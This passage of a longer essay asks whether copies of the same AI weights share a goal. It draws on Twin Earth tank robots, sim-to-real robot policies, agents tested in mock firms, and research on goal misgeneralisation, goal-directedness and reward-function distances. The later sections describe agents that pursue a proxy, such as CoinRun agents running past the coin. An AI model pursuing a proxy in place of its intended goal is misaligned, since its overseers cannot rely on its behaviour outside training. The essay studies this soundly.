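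Suppose now that each tank robot's controller includes a language model, and that both robots receive the instruction "Keep the tank full of water". If the staff at both sites speak ordinary English, "water" refers to H2O at both, even if nobody at B has noticed that the pipe carries something else. The instruction therefore requires both robots to keep their tanks full of H2O, and the robot at B isn't doing so.

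If B is on Twin Earth, the staff use "water" for the other liquid and mean that liquid in their instruction, but the robot's language model learned the word from text written on Earth. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many communities of speakers, since its training data come from so many places. They don't say which community takes precedence when two use the same word differently. The robot may still mean H2O if it is like a tourist who has just arrived, but if it is more like a translator whose job is to act on what the client means, the client's language should determine what it means by "water".

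A model's words can also refer to something that its goal does not concern. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only whether a model's words refer, and they set aside whether the model itself refers to anything by using them. A robot at site B could display the false message "The tank is full of water" even if the state that controls the valve concerns only a raised float. Shared language is good evidence for a shared goal only if the robot's actions depend on what the instruction means.

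### Verdicts on three pairs

The table compares two robots whose internal states match at the time of comparison, one at A with water and one at B with the other liquid. It assumes their goals concern the liquid and not just the gauge. In the last column, the robots follow an instruction to keep the tank full of "water", a word the people at B use for their own liquid.

| Pair of robots | Internal state | Present surroundings | Training history | Shared language |
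|---|---|---|---|---|
| One training run at A, with copies newly deployed at A and B | One goal | Two goals | One goal | No clear verdict: the training text and the local staff use the word differently |
| Separate training runs at A and B that reach the same weights, each robot staying where it trained | One goal | Two goals | Two goals | Two goals, if each model also learned from local text |
| One training run at A, with one copy moved to B and given long feedback that leaves its weights unchanged | One goal | Two goals | No clear verdict: the feedback may add a function without removing the old one | No clear verdict, though long use among B's speakers favours two |

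The "two goals" entries in the present-surroundings column depend on a theory that picks out the local liquid. Fodor's test seems to pick out a broader kind that includes both liquids, which would make every entry in that column "one goal". Buckner's theory gives two goals only if the robots can still learn and their sensors would eventually register some effect of the difference between the liquids. If everyone at both sites used "water" for H2O, every entry in the language column would be "one goal".

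Dennett's verdict depends on what people want the robots for, so his view doesn't fit in any single column. If the managers at both sites want drinking water, he can say that the robots share a goal in all three rows. If B's managers want coolant, he can say that the goals differ, but that the engineers at A may reasonably go on calling both machines water robots.

Ordinary deployment produces pairs like those in the first row, where different surroundings are not enough to show different goals. The second row, which matches Putnam's story, is the only one where present surroundings and training history both clearly imply two goals. Such pairs hardly ever arise by accident.

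## Policies trained in a simulator and run on a physical robot

Robot engineers often deliberately run the same weights in two different kinds of environment. They train a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions from sensor readings, on simulated objects and then use it to control a physical arm or hand. Lifting a cube is a common exercise. *Squint* (2026) describes a version in which the robot has to pick up a cube and move to a resting position, first in a simulator and then on a real arm. The policy trains on a cube that exists only as numbers in a computer's memory and then has to lift a solid one.

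### From the simulator to the hardware

A physics simulator stores each object's shape, mass, position and speed, and repeatedly calculates the positions and speeds a moment later. At regular intervals it gives the policy an observation, which may be some of these numbers or images rendered from them. The policy returns an action, such as a small change in the angle of each joint, and the simulator calculates the result. To run the trained policy on a physical robot, engineers keep the same weights but take observations from cameras and joint sensors and send actions to motors.

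Training in a simulator is cheap and doesn't damage the robot, but simulators are never perfectly accurate. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) lists differences in contact physics, visual appearance and the behaviour of the surroundings as causes of failure on real robots. Some inaccuracies are deliberate. For a cube-lifting task in *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), the developers sped up the simulator by switching off all collisions except those between the gripper's fingers and the cube, so the rest of the simulated arm could pass through the cube.

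Engineers can make the simulator more accurate, or they can vary it through domain randomisation, which changes the physics and appearance of the simulated world between episodes. The program may alter friction, weights, lighting, colours, camera angles and the delay between a command and a movement. A policy that copes with all these variations may also cope with the physical world, as if it were one more variation.

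### OpenAI's robot hand

The best-known early demonstration used a five-fingered humanoid robot hand. In OpenAI's *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), the hand turned a block to match a target orientation. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) repeated the block task and added a Rubik's cube.

The policy chose a movement for each of 20 joints about 12 times a second. On the physical hand, a motion-capture system located the fingertips, and a separate neural network estimated the block's position and orientation from three cameras. In training, the policy earned points for bringing the block closer to the target orientation, plus 5 for reaching it, and lost 20 for dropping the block. The simulator calculated the score from the block's exact orientation but gave the policy only noisy readings.

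In 2018 the researchers chose the ranges of randomisation manually. Akkaya and colleagues later automated this. Training started in a single simulated environment based on measurements of the physical hand. The program widened a setting's range whenever the policy did well enough at the edge of that range, and narrowed it when the policy did badly.

In the block task, a trial ended when the robot reached 50 targets in a row, dropped the block or ran out of time. Akkaya and colleagues (2019) tested each policy in 500 simulated trials and 10 physical ones, and the table gives the average number of targets reached.

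| Policy | In simulation | On the physical hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy, results from 2018 | 43.4 | 18.8 |
| The same weights, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 |
| New policy, ranges chosen by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longer and larger training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Of two policies trained for the same time, the one with manually chosen ranges did slightly better in simulation than the one with automatic ranges, but about five times worse on the robot hand. The second row shows how much the details of an environment matter even when the weights stay the same. Akkaya and colleagues presume the 2018 policy did worse because they had since changed both the hand and the simulator.

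For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software chose the moves and the policy only carried them out. In 2 of 10 attempts with a cube that had built-in sensors, the best policy completed a sequence as hard as solving a fully scrambled cube, but it never did so when it had to rely on cameras alone.

Randomising the simulator's appearance mattered even more than randomising its physics. When trained without randomised appearance, the network that estimated the Rubik's cube's orientation was off by about 4° on simulated images and 129° on real ones. Random guesses would be off by about 126° on average, so the network was no better than chance on real images. With randomised appearance, the errors were about 7° on simulated images and 8° on real ones.

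### How well simulation predicts success on hardware

In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran the same weights in a simulator and on a cheap 3D-printed arm. The simulator was a "digital twin", built to match one physical set-up. The arm had to put objects in a bin, place one object beside another or between two others, or push an object in a given direction. Hickok reproduced each of the 45 layouts on a real table by projecting the outlines of the simulated objects into the overhead camera's view.

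| System | Success in simulation | Success on the arm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol writing control code, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 84% | 64% |
| Galaxea 0.5 alone | 67% | 53% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24% | 16% |

The five systems ranked in the same order in both environments, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance. But all five succeeded more often in simulation. In 57 of the 225 pairs of trials, the system succeeded in simulation and failed on the arm, while the reverse happened in only 10. GR00T put a single object in the bin in all 9 simulated trials but only 3 of the 9 physical ones. Hickok largely blames the physical bin, which was much lighter than the simulated one and easier to knock out of place. A trial failed if the bin moved more than half an inch.

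Rankings from other simulators have been less reliable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with 1,115 trials on a real robot, again using five policies. It measures agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The simulators' average correlations were 0.40, 0.575 and 0.70. After the researchers briefly trained the policies on examples from the best simulator, its average rose to 0.875.

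A wrong order matters less when the policies are nearly equal. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), a humanoid robot's policy trained on real data succeeded 40% of the time in reality and 31% in simulation, while a policy trained on simulated data succeeded 35% of the time in reality and 39% in simulation. The simulator therefore ranked the two in the wrong order, but someone who relied on it would have chosen a policy only 5 percentage points worse in reality. A common measure of such mistakes is the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference in success between that policy and any other that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies. Here the difference is 5 points for both policies, so the average is also 5 points.

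*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) does the reverse, running eight policies trained on real robots inside a video generator. The generator takes a starting image and the robot's planned movements and produces the images the robot's cameras would receive next. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, the simulated success rates ranked the policies accurately but were lower than the real ones. The researchers also tested the best policy under four changes: a different background, small distracting objects, large distracting objects, and a different object to handle. Predicted and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86. *RoboWorld* (2026), which also uses a learned simulator, reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard of eight policies.

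Policies can also do well on hardware without training on real robots. *MolmoB0T* (2026) trained policies on 1.7 million simulated demonstrations with randomised lighting, surface materials, friction, camera positions and other properties. Its main policy succeeded in 79.2% of 120 real pick-and-place trials, compared with 39.2% for π0.5, whose training included more than 10,000 hours of real-world data. On the paper's simulated tasks, π0.5 averaged 10%.

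A simulator can also hide what a policy depends on. *SimRetract* (2026) describes a robot that takes over a surgical retractor from a surgeon's hand. Removing an input that marks the instrument in the camera image cut the grasp success rate from 94% to 88% in simulation, but from 90% to 22% on the robot. The policy could evidently find simulated retractors without the mark but usually couldn't find real ones.

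None of these figures directly shows what a policy's goal is about. A policy might aim to lift physical cubes and be bad at it, or aim to lift simulated cubes and lift physical ones by mistake.

### A brain taken out of the vat

In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam imagined brains that have always lived in a vat, connected to a computer that gives them the experiences of an ordinary life. Such a brain can think the words "There is a tree in front of me", but Putnam concludes that its word "tree" doesn't refer to real trees, because nothing connects its use of the word to them. The word might refer to trees in the image the computer creates, to the electrical impulses that cause the brain's tree experiences, or to the parts of the program that produce those impulses. The brain also cannot truthfully think "I am a brain in a vat", because its word "vat" doesn't refer to real vats.

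If a policy's goal gets its meaning the way a word used by a brain in a vat does, "lift the cube" is about simulated cubes. The comparison fits OpenAI's robot hand quite well, because its control policy was trained entirely in simulation. Installing the policy on hardware is like taking the brain out of the vat and giving it a body. At first, the brain would presumably still mean by "tree" what it had meant the day before, just as Oscar's word "water" would still refer to water after an overnight move to Twin Earth. The policy would then still be trying to turn a simulated block, although the hand is holding a physical one.

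The Gemini policies are more like someone who grew up normally and was put in a vat last night. Her word "tree" still refers to real trees, so she is wrong when she thinks she is looking at one. If we judge by training history, a Gemini policy in the video generator likewise has a goal about physical objects, which nothing in the video can satisfy.

In Putnam's story, however, the vat and its computer came about by chance and had no designers, so the program has no connection to real trees. OpenAI's engineers recorded how the joints of the physical hand moved and adjusted the simulated hand to match, so the weights are causally connected to physical hands through those measurements. A theorist who accepts that a chain of speakers connects Luke to Peano may accept this chain as well.

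Many recent policies have also learned from data from outside the simulator. The MolmoB0T policies never trained on data from a real robot, but the main one contains a vision-language model already trained on a large collection of images and text, which presumably included many pictures of physical objects. Hickok's learned policies trained only on simulated demonstrations of his tasks, but at least some of them had earlier learned from other robots. In such cases, a policy's training history doesn't clearly favour the view that its goal is about simulated cubes.

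### Are simulated cubes real?

On Chalmers's view, a goal about simulated cubes is about real objects, and a policy could achieve it in training. In "The Matrix as Metaphysics", he argues that people who had spent their whole lives in a simulation would have mostly true beliefs. They would have hands and tables, which would ultimately consist of computation. In *Reality+* (2022), he argues more generally that virtual objects are real digital objects, made of data in a computer, and that they affect one another and users.

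Chalmers and Putnam broadly agree about what words refer to when the speaker has always lived in a simulation, so Chalmers's view doesn't by itself give the policy a different goal. His view does imply that when the simulated cube rises during training, something real happens to a real digital object, so a policy whose goal concerns such objects has succeeded.

This is easy to accept for a physics simulator, which keeps a record of the cube even while the cube is out of sight. It is harder to say which data would be the cube in the video generator, because it predicts images without keeping a separate record of each object. Choromanski and colleagues show an object appearing from nowhere while the gripper is handling something else. If a virtual cube has to be a lasting piece of data, there may be no virtual cube in some generated videos that show one.

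Chalmers also distinguishes words that apply to virtual things in their ordinary sense from words that don't. A calculator program is a real calculator because it calculates, but a car in a racing game is not a real car. "Cube" seems to fall in between. The corners of a simulated cube have coordinates that satisfy the geometrical definition, but the cube takes up no physical space. If only the cube's geometry and its response to a push matter, "lift the cube" can apply to simulated and physical cubes in the same sense.

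### The designers' purpose and randomised training

Most engineers who simulate a cube want a robot that can lift physical ones. If their purpose determines the policy's goal, as it does for Dennett's coin detector, the goal is about physical cubes, and training was practice in which the policy never achieved it. This view explains why engineers call a policy that works only in simulation a failure.

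However, if the purpose people have for a policy determines its goal, that goal can depend on plans that never affect the weights. Hickok's leaderboard includes nine learned policies, and only four of them later controlled the physical arm. Suppose a laboratory trains a policy only to compete on a simulated leaderboard, and a month later somebody buys an arm and installs the same weights. Either the policy's goal has changed from being about simulated objects to being about physical ones, or the two copies now have different goals. Dennett could accept either result.

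Randomised training suggests that the goal is about what simulated and physical blocks have in common. By the end of training, OpenAI's simulator was varying the sides of the block from 4.6 to 6.4 cm, its mass from 23 to 179 g, and gravity from about 60% to 140% of Earth's, so the hand's success can't depend on the details of any one simulated block. The explanation is more general, roughly that there was a rigid object at the reported position and it moved when the fingers pushed it. This is also true of a physical block. Selection-based theories identify a goal by the conditions that explain past successes, which is a reason to describe this goal in terms of the features the blocks share.

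The argument has a gap because every block in training was simulated, however much the program randomised it, just as every tank at site A contained water. One possible reply is that the policy succeeded because the blocks were rigid and easy to push, not because they were simulated. But by the same reasoning, the float rose because of the water's density, not its chemistry. Anyone who thinks that training at site A made water the goal has already rejected this kind of reply, and should hesitate to use it for blocks.

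How well the common structure describes what a system has learned also depends on its training. OpenAI's vision network trained without randomisation worked on simulated images but did no better than chance on real ones, so it must have relied on features that only the simulated images had. It makes little sense to say that this network had learned to track cubes in general. That description fits the network trained with randomisation much better, because it was almost equally accurate on both kinds of image.

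On all three accounts, the copy in the simulator and the copy on the robot have the same goal. The accounts differ on what that goal is, and therefore on which copy can achieve it. The copies have different goals only if each copy's goal depends on its current surroundings, and so concerns the kind of cube it is now dealing with.

### One failed grasp

Suppose a policy has learned in simulation to lift a cube to a height of 17 cm. On a real table, the gripper closes around a cube more slippery than any in training. The cube rises 4 cm, slides out and falls. Real robots do have trouble with slippery objects. In *Video2Policy* (2025), a lifting policy succeeded 72% of the time in simulation and 47% in the real world, partly because it had difficulty gripping things like cups. Yang and colleagues would classify the cube example as a dropped object, which they distinguish from a failure to grasp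 the object.

| What the goal is about | Simulated cube reaches 17 cm | Physical cube reaches 17 cm | Physical cube slips at 4 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated cubes | Success | Failure: wrong kind of cube | Failure: wrong kind of cube |
| Physical cubes | Only a rehearsal | Success | Failure: the grip didn't hold |
| Anything with the common structure | Success | Success | Failure: the grip didn't hold, if such slippery cubes count |
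| The kind of cube the copy now deals with | Success | Success | Failure: the grip didn't hold |

If the goal is about simulated cubes, the policy made its mistake before the cube slipped, when it treated a physical cube as its target. Every physical trial by a policy with such a goal is then a failure, including those that Hickok counted as successes. An engineer can't use this standard to fix the gripper, because it treats a dropped cube and a lifted one alike. But that doesn't prove the account wrong, since many philosophers accept that Oscar would also fail every time he went to fetch water on Twin Earth.

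If the goal is about physical cubes, the error is that the cube fell, and the policy should have gripped harder or lifted more slowly. The designers' purpose may still leave the exact goal unclear, because designers sometimes define success differently in the simulator and on the robot. In MuJoCo Playground, a simulated lift has to reach 17 cm, but on the physical robot a stable grasp and a lift of at least 10 cm are enough. A cube that rises to 12 cm and stays in the gripper would therefore pass the physical test but fail the simulated one. The lower height is probably a convenient way to score the physical trials, but the weights don't determine which height the policy should aim for.

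If the goal is about the common structure, we have to decide how much that structure includes. One version requires only a rigid object that the gripper can reach, so the slippery cube qualifies and the policy failed to lift it. A stricter version also requires friction within the training range. The slippery cube then falls outside the goal, and the policy's error was to treat it as a suitable object, much as it would be an error to lift a physical cube if the goal were about simulated ones. The less strict version seems better, because the designers widened the range of friction so that the policy would cope with surfaces they hadn't measured. It would be odd if every surface outside that range were also outside the goal.

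### Why the copies are seldom exact twins

A policy in a simulator and the same policy on a robot almost never have the same internal state for long. In Hickok's study, the real room did not appear in the training data, so the cameras produced different images from the start. Even a policy that receives only numbers would be unlikely to stay in the same state in both places. The inputs to OpenAI's Rubik's cube policy included 15 numbers for the fingertips, 3 for the cube's position and 4 for its orientation. If each of these 22 numbers, after rounding, had an independent 90% chance of matching between the simulator and the hand, all 22 would match at a given step about 10% of the time. The chance that they would all match for 12 steps in a row, or about a second, would be less than one in a trillion.

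Delays also cause the copies to receive readings at different times. If the physical cameras lag by one step, the copy on the hand receives each reading one step after the copy in the simulator does. The timing difference is larger for Hickok's language-model agent. The simulator pauses while the model computes its next move, but on the real table a ball that has started to roll keeps rolling while the arm holds still.

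Some of the differences also last, because the policy has a memory. Akkaya and colleagues trained a small network to predict, from the internal memory of OpenAI's policy, whether a simulated cube was larger or smaller than average. The predictions were no better than chance at the start, but they were right more than 80% of the time after the policy had handled the cube for a while. Two copies that handle cubes of different sizes therefore come to store different information, as Dennett expected of systems with rich connections to the world.

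But the copies may detect many differences without detecting that one cube is simulated and the other is physical. Randomised training makes this more likely, because it teaches the policy to treat the physical cube as one more variation. The question of whether the copies share a goal therefore remains, as it did when the pump at site B hummed at a different pitch.

Engineers could record everything the physical robot's sensors deliver and feed the recording to a second copy of the policy. If both copies started with the same memory and their arithmetic were deterministic, the second would go through the same internal states and issue the same commands as the first. The first copy would be lifting a solid cube, but the second copy's commands would have no effect, because the recording would continue unchanged whatever commands it issued. Even someone who judges a copy's goals by its present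 surroundings may doubt that the second copy is dealing with a cube at all.

### Fictional firms and real ones

Language-model agents raise a similar question when developers test them in mock workplaces. Suppose one copy is told to help a real firm pay its suppliers, and another is told to do the same for an invented firm with made-up emails and a practice bank account. Parts of the second task are as real as the first, such as correcting a sum in a spreadsheet. But the invented firm has no suppliers, so if the goal is that suppliers get their money, the second copy can't achieve it. The model learned words such as "firm" and "supplier" mostly from text about real ones, so judging by its training, the copy in the test has a goal about real suppliers and is in the position of the person kidnapped into a vat. If the goal is only to carry out the duties in the instructions with whatever accounts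 and messages are available, both copies have it and both can succeed. The testers' purpose suggests a third answer, because they want to learn how the model behaves and don't care whether anyone gets paid. As with the cubes, whether the copies have the same goal depends on how we describe it, and the two are exact twins only if the mock records match the real firm's in every detail that reaches the model.

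## Testing what two copies are pursuing

Watching the two tank robots cannot show whether they have the same goal, because identical copies move their valves the same way whatever their goals are about.

A useful test needs two changes to the ordinary set-up. The robot has to be able to detect the difference between the liquids, since otherwise it can't act on a preference. It also has to have a choice between them. With only one pipe, it might fill the tank with the wrong liquid simply because an empty tank would be worse.

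Two copies that receive identical information will give the same answers on any test. A test can show which description of a goal fits the state they share, such as "water" or "whatever this site supplies". The tester then has to work out whether that description refers to the same liquid at both sites.

### Three trials at site B

Suppose the robot's controller includes a language model, so the robot can read. Engineers at site B add a second pipe, which carries water. They give the robot a laboratory report that identifies the liquid in each pipe and which one the site has always supplied. In each trial, the robot fills an empty tank from the pipe it chooses.

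The tester starts with three hypotheses about the robot's goal, each with probability 1/3: it is after water, the local liquid, or anything that trips the sensor. Allowing for occasional mistakes, the tester expects a robot after water to choose water 90% of the time, and one after the local liquid to choose water 10% of the time. Both liquids trip the sensor, so a robot with the third goal should choose water half the time.

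Suppose the robot chooses water in all three trials. By Bayes' rule, the tester multiplies each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of that result if the hypothesis is true, then divides by the total. The chances under the three hypotheses are 0.9³ = 0.729, 0.1³ = 0.001 and 0.5³ = 0.125, which add up to 0.855. The starting probabilities are equal, so they cancel, and the probability that the goal is water is 0.729 / 0.855, or about 85%.

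| What the goal is | Chance of choosing water | After one choice of water | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.9 | 60% | 76% | 85% |
| The local liquid | 0.1 | 7% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Anything that trips the sensor | 0.5 | 33% | 23% | 15% |

The third hypothesis can't be ruled out because an indifferent robot would have a one in eight chance of choosing water three times in a row. The robot would have to choose water eight times in a row to raise the probability of the first hypothesis above 99%. If it had chosen the local liquid once in the three trials, the sensor hypothesis would be the most likely at 58%, compared with 38% for water.

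The test has to take place at site B. At site A the local liquid is water, so the first two hypotheses both predict that the robot will choose water. If it chose water three times there, the two hypotheses would still be equally probable, at 46% each.

These figures depend on the starting probabilities. A tester who began with 90% on the sensor hypothesis, and split the rest evenly, would still give that hypothesis a probability of about 75% after three choices of water.

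They also assume that the trials are independent. A copy with fixed weights and the same context may repeat its behavior, so three identical trials may provide no more evidence than one. The engineers should vary the details and swap the pipes between trials, because a robot that always opens the left valve would appear to be seeking water if the water were always on the left.

An even split could mean that the robot is indifferent or that it failed to use the report. The tester can check by telling it to fill the tank from the water pipe. If it can't follow that instruction, its earlier choices aren't evidence about its goal. A robot that has only a float and can't read would split its choices evenly no matter which liquid its training had made its goal.

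### Whether the test creates the preference

When visitors teach Dennett's tribe chemistry, its members have to decide what "glug" means, but their decision doesn't show that the word already had that meaning. Likewise, the laboratory report may have led the robot to act on a distinction between the two liquids that its goal didn't previously include.

Unlike the tribe's visitors, the tester can start again from the same state. Engineers can load the same weights and memory into fresh copies and give each a different report on the two liquids. One report might list the local liquid first, another might give only chemical formulas, and a third might leave out the formulas and describe how each liquid behaves when it freezes. If all the copies choose water, the wording of a single report can't be the reason, so their starting state must be part of the explanation. If the choice changes with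 the wording, the robot is like the tribe, and the tester shouldn't attribute to it a goal that favours either liquid.

Consistent choices show that the robot was already disposed to choose water once it had the information, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. But they don't refute Dennett, who could accept this and deny that the disposition amounts to having water as a goal. Buckner's theory, under which what a state is about depends on what error correction would lead it to track, gives the test more support. But the tester has only added a report to the robot's context, and reading a report isn't the same as learning from failed predictions.

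### Agents that learned the wrong goal

Researchers have run tests like this on small game-playing agents, usually to find out whether an agent learned the goal its trainers intended. The best-known example is *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). It used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

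They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour, as "water" and "clear liquid" did at site A. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, scattering the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to make the agent go for coins anywhere.

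Moving the coin ruled out one hypothesis but left several others. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". An agent that ignores coins also runs into some by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A program that only cycled through three rightward moves got it in 55.50%, so the trained agent's result is little, if any, evidence that it was pursuing coins.

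Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues is closer to the choice at site B. They trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. In 102 runs, not counting those in which the red line blocked the way, it went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not rewarded either colour or shape over the other.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, offered such choices on a much larger scale. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, some with one target and some with two in succession. Then they tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and placed each pair in 100 mazes. Some of the objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen in training.

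The agents' choices were surprisingly predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agent would choose more often. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs of objects, and the predictions were right for 89.73% of the rest. The choices also depended on the order of training, as agents kept favouring features of their first target after training on a second target that lacked them.

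This weakens the glug objection somewhat. The agents had never had to choose between most of these objects in training, yet their preferences were consistent and reflected their histories, so the test can't have created those preferences from nothing. But the experiments used one kind of network, one kind of task and one training run for each sequence of targets. Which feature an agent will follow is also hard to predict. Shape tended to matter more than colour in these mazes, whereas the agent that chose the yellow gem had followed colour.

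*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines the situations, or "levels", in which such a test can work. It compares a true goal with a proxy, a different goal that leads to similar behaviour in training. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, and "distinguishing" if some policy that is best for the proxy does badly by the true goal. If the true goal is water and the proxy is any clear liquid, every day at site A is non-distinguishing, so no amount of further practice there would separate the two goals.

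A few distinguishing levels may not be enough to correct an agent during training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on random levels of three maze games. In two of the games, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of the levels were distinguishing, while in the third, about 1% was enough. They also tried methods that select levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. These methods found distinguishing levels more often and usually worked with fewer of them.

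### Measuring how well a goal fits

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives a way to calculate how strongly behaviour supports a proposed goal. It starts from Dennett's view that we may attribute a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. The tester supplies a utility function, which says how good each outcome is, and a causal model, which says what affects what. The measure is how much better the tester can predict the system's choices by assuming it pursues high utility, with some level of skill, than by assuming it chooses at random.

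In their example, a mouse has cheese either to its left or to its right, and it moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction of this kind gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average score of that prediction is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2, or about −0.50. A prediction that gives each direction a probability of 0.5 scores ln 0.5, or about −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness towards the cheese. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random gets 0.

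MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system always scores zero for outcomes it cannot affect. Before the engineers add the second pipe, the robot at site B can't put water in its tank, so it scores zero for the goal "tank full of water". Its twin at site A can score well above zero. But if the utility function depends only on the gauge, the two robots get the same score. A tester therefore can't use the measure to decide between internal state and present surroundings as a standard, because choosing which variables to include already settles much of that question.

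A score of zero also doesn't prove that the robot at B lacks water as a goal. Oscar could search Twin Earth for water all his life without any chance of finding it. MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure concerns the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness.

The basic measure also doesn't distinguish pursuing a goal from avoiding it. A robot that chooses water 90% of the time and one that chooses it 10% of the time both score about 0.37 for the goal of water, so the tester also has to check which liquid each robot chose more often. MacDermott and colleagues suggest a version that gives a negative score when a system does worse than chance.

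### The distance between two reward functions

A tester who has a reward function for each copy, perhaps inferred from its choices, can measure how different the functions are in several ways. Subtracting one set of numbers from the other works badly, because the numbers can differ even when the same policy is best under both functions. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing which policy is best. So does potential shaping, which gives a bonus for reaching certain states and takes it back when the system leaves them.

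In *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) proposed EPIC, a measure of the distance between two reward functions. EPIC first removes the effect of any shaping, then calculates the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards over a range of transitions, or steps from one state to another. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent functions to 1 for exact opposites. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that shifting, rescaling or shaping either function leaves this distance unchanged.

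Gleave and colleagues use an example that suits the tank robots to show why watching a system isn't enough. Suppose a user prefers state A to B and B to C, but the system has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The system will go to A, as the user wants, but if A becomes unreachable, it will go to C, the state the user likes least.

Suppose two reward functions for a tank robot both give 2 points for a tank of water. The first gives 1 for an empty tank and 0 for a tank of site B's liquid, and the second swaps those two values. At site A, both reward a robot for filling the tank. At site B, before the second pipe arrives, the first rewards it for keeping the valve shut and the second for opening it. If EPIC weights the three outcomes equally, the functions' correlation and distance are both 0.5.

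EPIC gives this answer for both sites because it doesn't use an environment's dynamics, the rules that determine what each action leads to. It counts transitions that are impossible at a site, since they might be possible somewhere else. This is useful when the environment may change, but *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) points out that it causes trouble when the reward function was learned from data. A home robot never teleports across the room in its training data, so its learned reward for doing so could be almost any number. The paper's measure, DARD, uses a model of the environment to keep the comparison close to transitions that can happen.

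STARC, a distance between reward functions from Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), also depends on the environment's dynamics. It is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order in that environment. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the new environment's dynamics when judging a reward function outside the environment where a program learned it.

The table applies the three measures to the two tank functions, assuming that DARD and STARC count only outcomes that can occur at each site. The last column gives each measure's correlation with regret in a test that Skalse and colleagues ran on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. Regret is how much reward an agent loses under one function by following the best policy for the other.

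| Measure | Uses the environment's dynamics? | Distance at site A | Distance at site B, one pipe | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | No | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.778 |
| DARD | Yes | 0 | 1 (the maximum) | 0.782 |
| STARC | Yes | 0 | The maximum | 0.856 |

A DARD or STARC distance of zero at site A does not guarantee that the two functions will agree at site B. An EPIC distance of 0.5 would at least indicate that they might disagree somewhere.

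All three measures also require the tester to list the possible states, and choosing what to list settles part of the philosophical question. With only "full" and "empty" on the list, the tester can't express the difference between a goal of water and a goal of B's liquid. Adding chemical composition fixes this, but the tester still has to decide which function belongs to which robot.

### Predicting a copy in a changed environment

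In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out how far a tester can predict what a copy will do at a new site from records of what it did at an old one. They assume that the system has an internal model of causes and effects and chooses whatever that model predicts will give the highest utility. They also assume that the model correctly predicts the effects of the system's decisions in the environment where the records come from.

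Even then, the records may give no indication of what the AI will choose next. In an example from Bellot and colleagues, an AI chooses between two treatments whose results also depend on blood pressure. In the records, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%. The AI then has to treat people who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one value. Bellot and colleagues construct two internal models that fit all the records equally well. In one, treatment 1 will now work for 80% of patients and treatment 0 for 20%. In the other, treatment 0 will work for 80% and treatment 1 for 40%. Nobody can tell from the records which model the AI has, or predict which treatment it will choose.

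If the new condition was already common in the old environment, an observer may be able to use records from that environment to rule out some decisions. Records from several environments narrow the possibilities further. But Bellot and colleagues prove that the old records can't rule out any decision if the AI learns that something has changed and the observer doesn't know how it changed.

The tank robots present an additional problem because these results assume that the observer can see the utility the system is trying to maximise. If the system is instead pursuing a proxy, and nobody knows how the proxy relates to what the observer sees, the records again rule out nothing. A tester trying to find out whether the robots' goal is water, the local liquid or a gauge reading faces this problem.

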